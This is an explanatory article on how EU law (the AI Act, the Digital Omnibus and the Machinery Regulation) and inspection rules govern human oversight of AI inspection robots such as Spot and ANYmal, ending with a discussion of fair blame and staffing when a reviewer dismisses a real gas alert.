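The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

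Article 26 applies to the deployer, here the plant. The plant must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. The dates that matter for inspection robots are now:

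| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I, and by this date new AI requirements for machinery |

A high-risk system already on the market when its compliance date arrives stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly. The Omnibus's introductory text extends this exemption to new units of the same model. The text leaves unclear whether a new vision-language model behind an existing inspection service counts as a significant change. This matters for a vendor like Boston Dynamics, which replaces such models without customers having to update anything.

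### Is an inspection robot a safety component?

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that serve as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55 describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's health and safety. Refineries and cement works aren't on the list. The rule also applies only if the authorities have designated the operator as a critical entity, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

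The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, includes a robot that regularly patrols a heating plant. The Commission considers it outside the high-risk category because it can only detect problems, not prevent them or intervene. Most of today's inspection robots fit this description, so their owners probably have no duties under Articles 14 and 26.

That answer is provisional. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026), lawyers who advise on AI in machines. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component in July, after the draft was published.

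The Commission's reasoning about the robot is also hard to reconcile with its other examples. It counts a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, although the description mentions only recognition. According to McCann FitzGerald, the six safety functions in the guidelines include detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, which a robot does when it looks for gas leaks.

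A more convincing test is whether the plant depends on the robot. The Commission excludes a warning system for power cuts because it is only one precaution among several and the grid can run safely without it. A plant that removed its fixed detectors because it had bought a robot could hardly make that argument about the robot. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system can be a safety component because of the danger its failure would create, even if nobody intended it for safety. The Omnibus definition still covers such systems.

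A robot's category can also change with its job. The Commission counts camera, radar and drone systems that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as safety components. A robot might therefore fall under the high-risk rules when it guards the fence at night, but not when it photographs transformers by day. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't prevent a high-risk classification, according to Cuatrecasas, another law firm.

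### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) introduces the role of a supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery, who watches the machine remotely but not necessarily all the time. Through the supervisory function, this person may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must perform its safety functions by itself even while following the supervisor's orders.

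The robot must either work in a protected enclosure or detect nearby people and obstacles, and in some cases it must do both. Its emergency stop must follow the same rule as a plant shutdown, so releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

The requirement that a machine must not be able to operate when its supervisory function is inactive could be awkward for inspection robots, because ANYmal and Spot can both continue a mission without a connection. On a strict reading, such a robot would have to stop as soon as it lost contact, which could leave it stranded wherever a thick wall blocked the signal. A manufacturer could reply that the surveillance need not be permanent and that the rule applies only "where relevant", but that reading allows a robot to walk among people while nobody can stop it remotely.

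Driving the robot up to a valve for a closer look goes beyond supervision. Under the regulation, someone who guides a machine by remote control counts as its driver. The machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control or an expected signal doesn't arrive in time. A control room that both supervises and drives its robots must meet both sets of rules.

The regulation does not cover some inspection robots. It excludes machinery on seagoing vessels and mobile offshore units, and machinery for nuclear installations if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. It also excludes drones to the extent that aviation law already covers the same safety requirements.

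For AI in machinery, the Omnibus replaced most direct duties under the AI Act with requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must reflect Article 14, on design for oversight, but need not reflect Article 26, on deployers' duties. A robot that is high-risk only because it is a machine may therefore have well-designed controls, while AI law does not require the plant to provide competent people to use them.

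### Inspections that need a qualified person

In some inspections, the law or an industry body requires a particular person to reach the conclusion. The International Association of Classification Societies, whose members certify most of the world's large ships, lets drones and crawlers replace a surveyor's close-up examination of a hull. A surveyor must still attend, be satisfied with how the images are presented, and be able to talk to the robot's operator throughout. If the robot reveals damage, the surveyor can insist on a traditional examination.

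Britain's Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 require a "competent person" to examine equipment such as boilers and sign a written report. If they find imminent danger, the plant may not run the equipment until it is repaired. A robot can supply pictures for the examination, but the competent person decides whether pictures are enough. They would not be enough for the kind of corrosion that burst the pipe at Richmond, because the steel had thinned from the inside.

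Nuclear safeguards inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. As part of this work, they find sealed containers, compare each seal's number with a paper list, pull on the seal and check it for tampering. *Inspecta 1.0* (Kakish, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes a digital assistant for these tasks from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A smartphone app reads the seal numbers and checks them against the list, and the team is adding a Spot robot with an arm.

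The inspector tells the robot when to begin, and someone from the facility escorts it. The robot then must find a container, move into position and handle the seal. The team wrote a separate program for each task so that the inspector can change the plan between them. In the demonstration, the robot left its dock, moved into a pose, took a picture and returned. The team was still training it to recognise containers and left the arm movements for reaching seals to future work.

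Kakish and colleagues want the robot to complement the inspector, not replace them. A number the robot reads is easy to check, but deciding whether a scratch is wear or tampering takes judgement. A state that had diverted material would also have a strong motive to deceive the camera. The conclusion should therefore come from a person who can become suspicious, demand another look and answer to the Agency for the result.

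An inspector's signature adds nothing if the inspector merely accepts several thousand images that software has marked as normal. The inspector should choose some images to examine without knowing how the software marked them, and the report should list the surfaces that the robot could not see.

### When a reviewer dismisses a real alert

Suppose a reviewer dismisses a gas alert as false and the gas then injures a contractor. The reviewer made the mistake, but others may share the responsibility. Since 1989, EU law has made employers responsible for their workers' safety, and a worker's own duties don't remove that responsibility. The manufacturer may also have to compensate the injured person if the software was defective. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product for this purpose. A sales contract that tells the buyer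 to verify every result may help the seller in a dispute with the buyer, but it doesn't bind the contractor, who never signed it.

Whether it is fair to blame the reviewer depends first on how much time they had. If a plant assigns one reviewer twenty robots, leaving about two minutes for each alert, it can't reasonably blame them for missing a leak that takes ten minutes to find. The reviewer must be able to mark an alert as unresolved and pass it on without penalty.

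Reviewers also need the authority to send the robot back, wake the duty manager and order simple precautions, such as clearing the area, without first asking permission. If they have to justify every needless callout but nobody ever checks the alerts they dismiss, they have an incentive to dismiss more.

Training should cover both the plant and the software, including the software's typical mistakes and the hazards it can't detect. Since July, the AI Act has required companies only to support their staff's understanding of AI, not to guarantee any particular level. Test cases with known answers are a better check of whether a reviewer is ready, and the plant should run them before making anyone answerable for real alerts.

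Even under good conditions, reviewers will dismiss some real alerts. Twenty robots report about 11 real hazards a day, so reviewers who wrongly dismiss 10% of them make about one such mistake a day. If the plant punished each mistake, it would soon lose its reviewers or be left with ones who confirm every alert. For a hazard that can kill, the plant should never have made one person's judgement the only protection.

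If a reviewer dismissed an alert before an accident, investigators can mix the same alert into the queues of five other reviewers, with the same evidence and time limit. If most of them dismiss it too, the cause is probably the screen, the time limit or the training. If all five confirm it, the investigators should still find out how long the first reviewer had been on duty before blaming carelessness. Besides the name of the person who dismissed the alert, the log should show who set the alert limit, who approved the staffing and how many alerts were waiting at the time.
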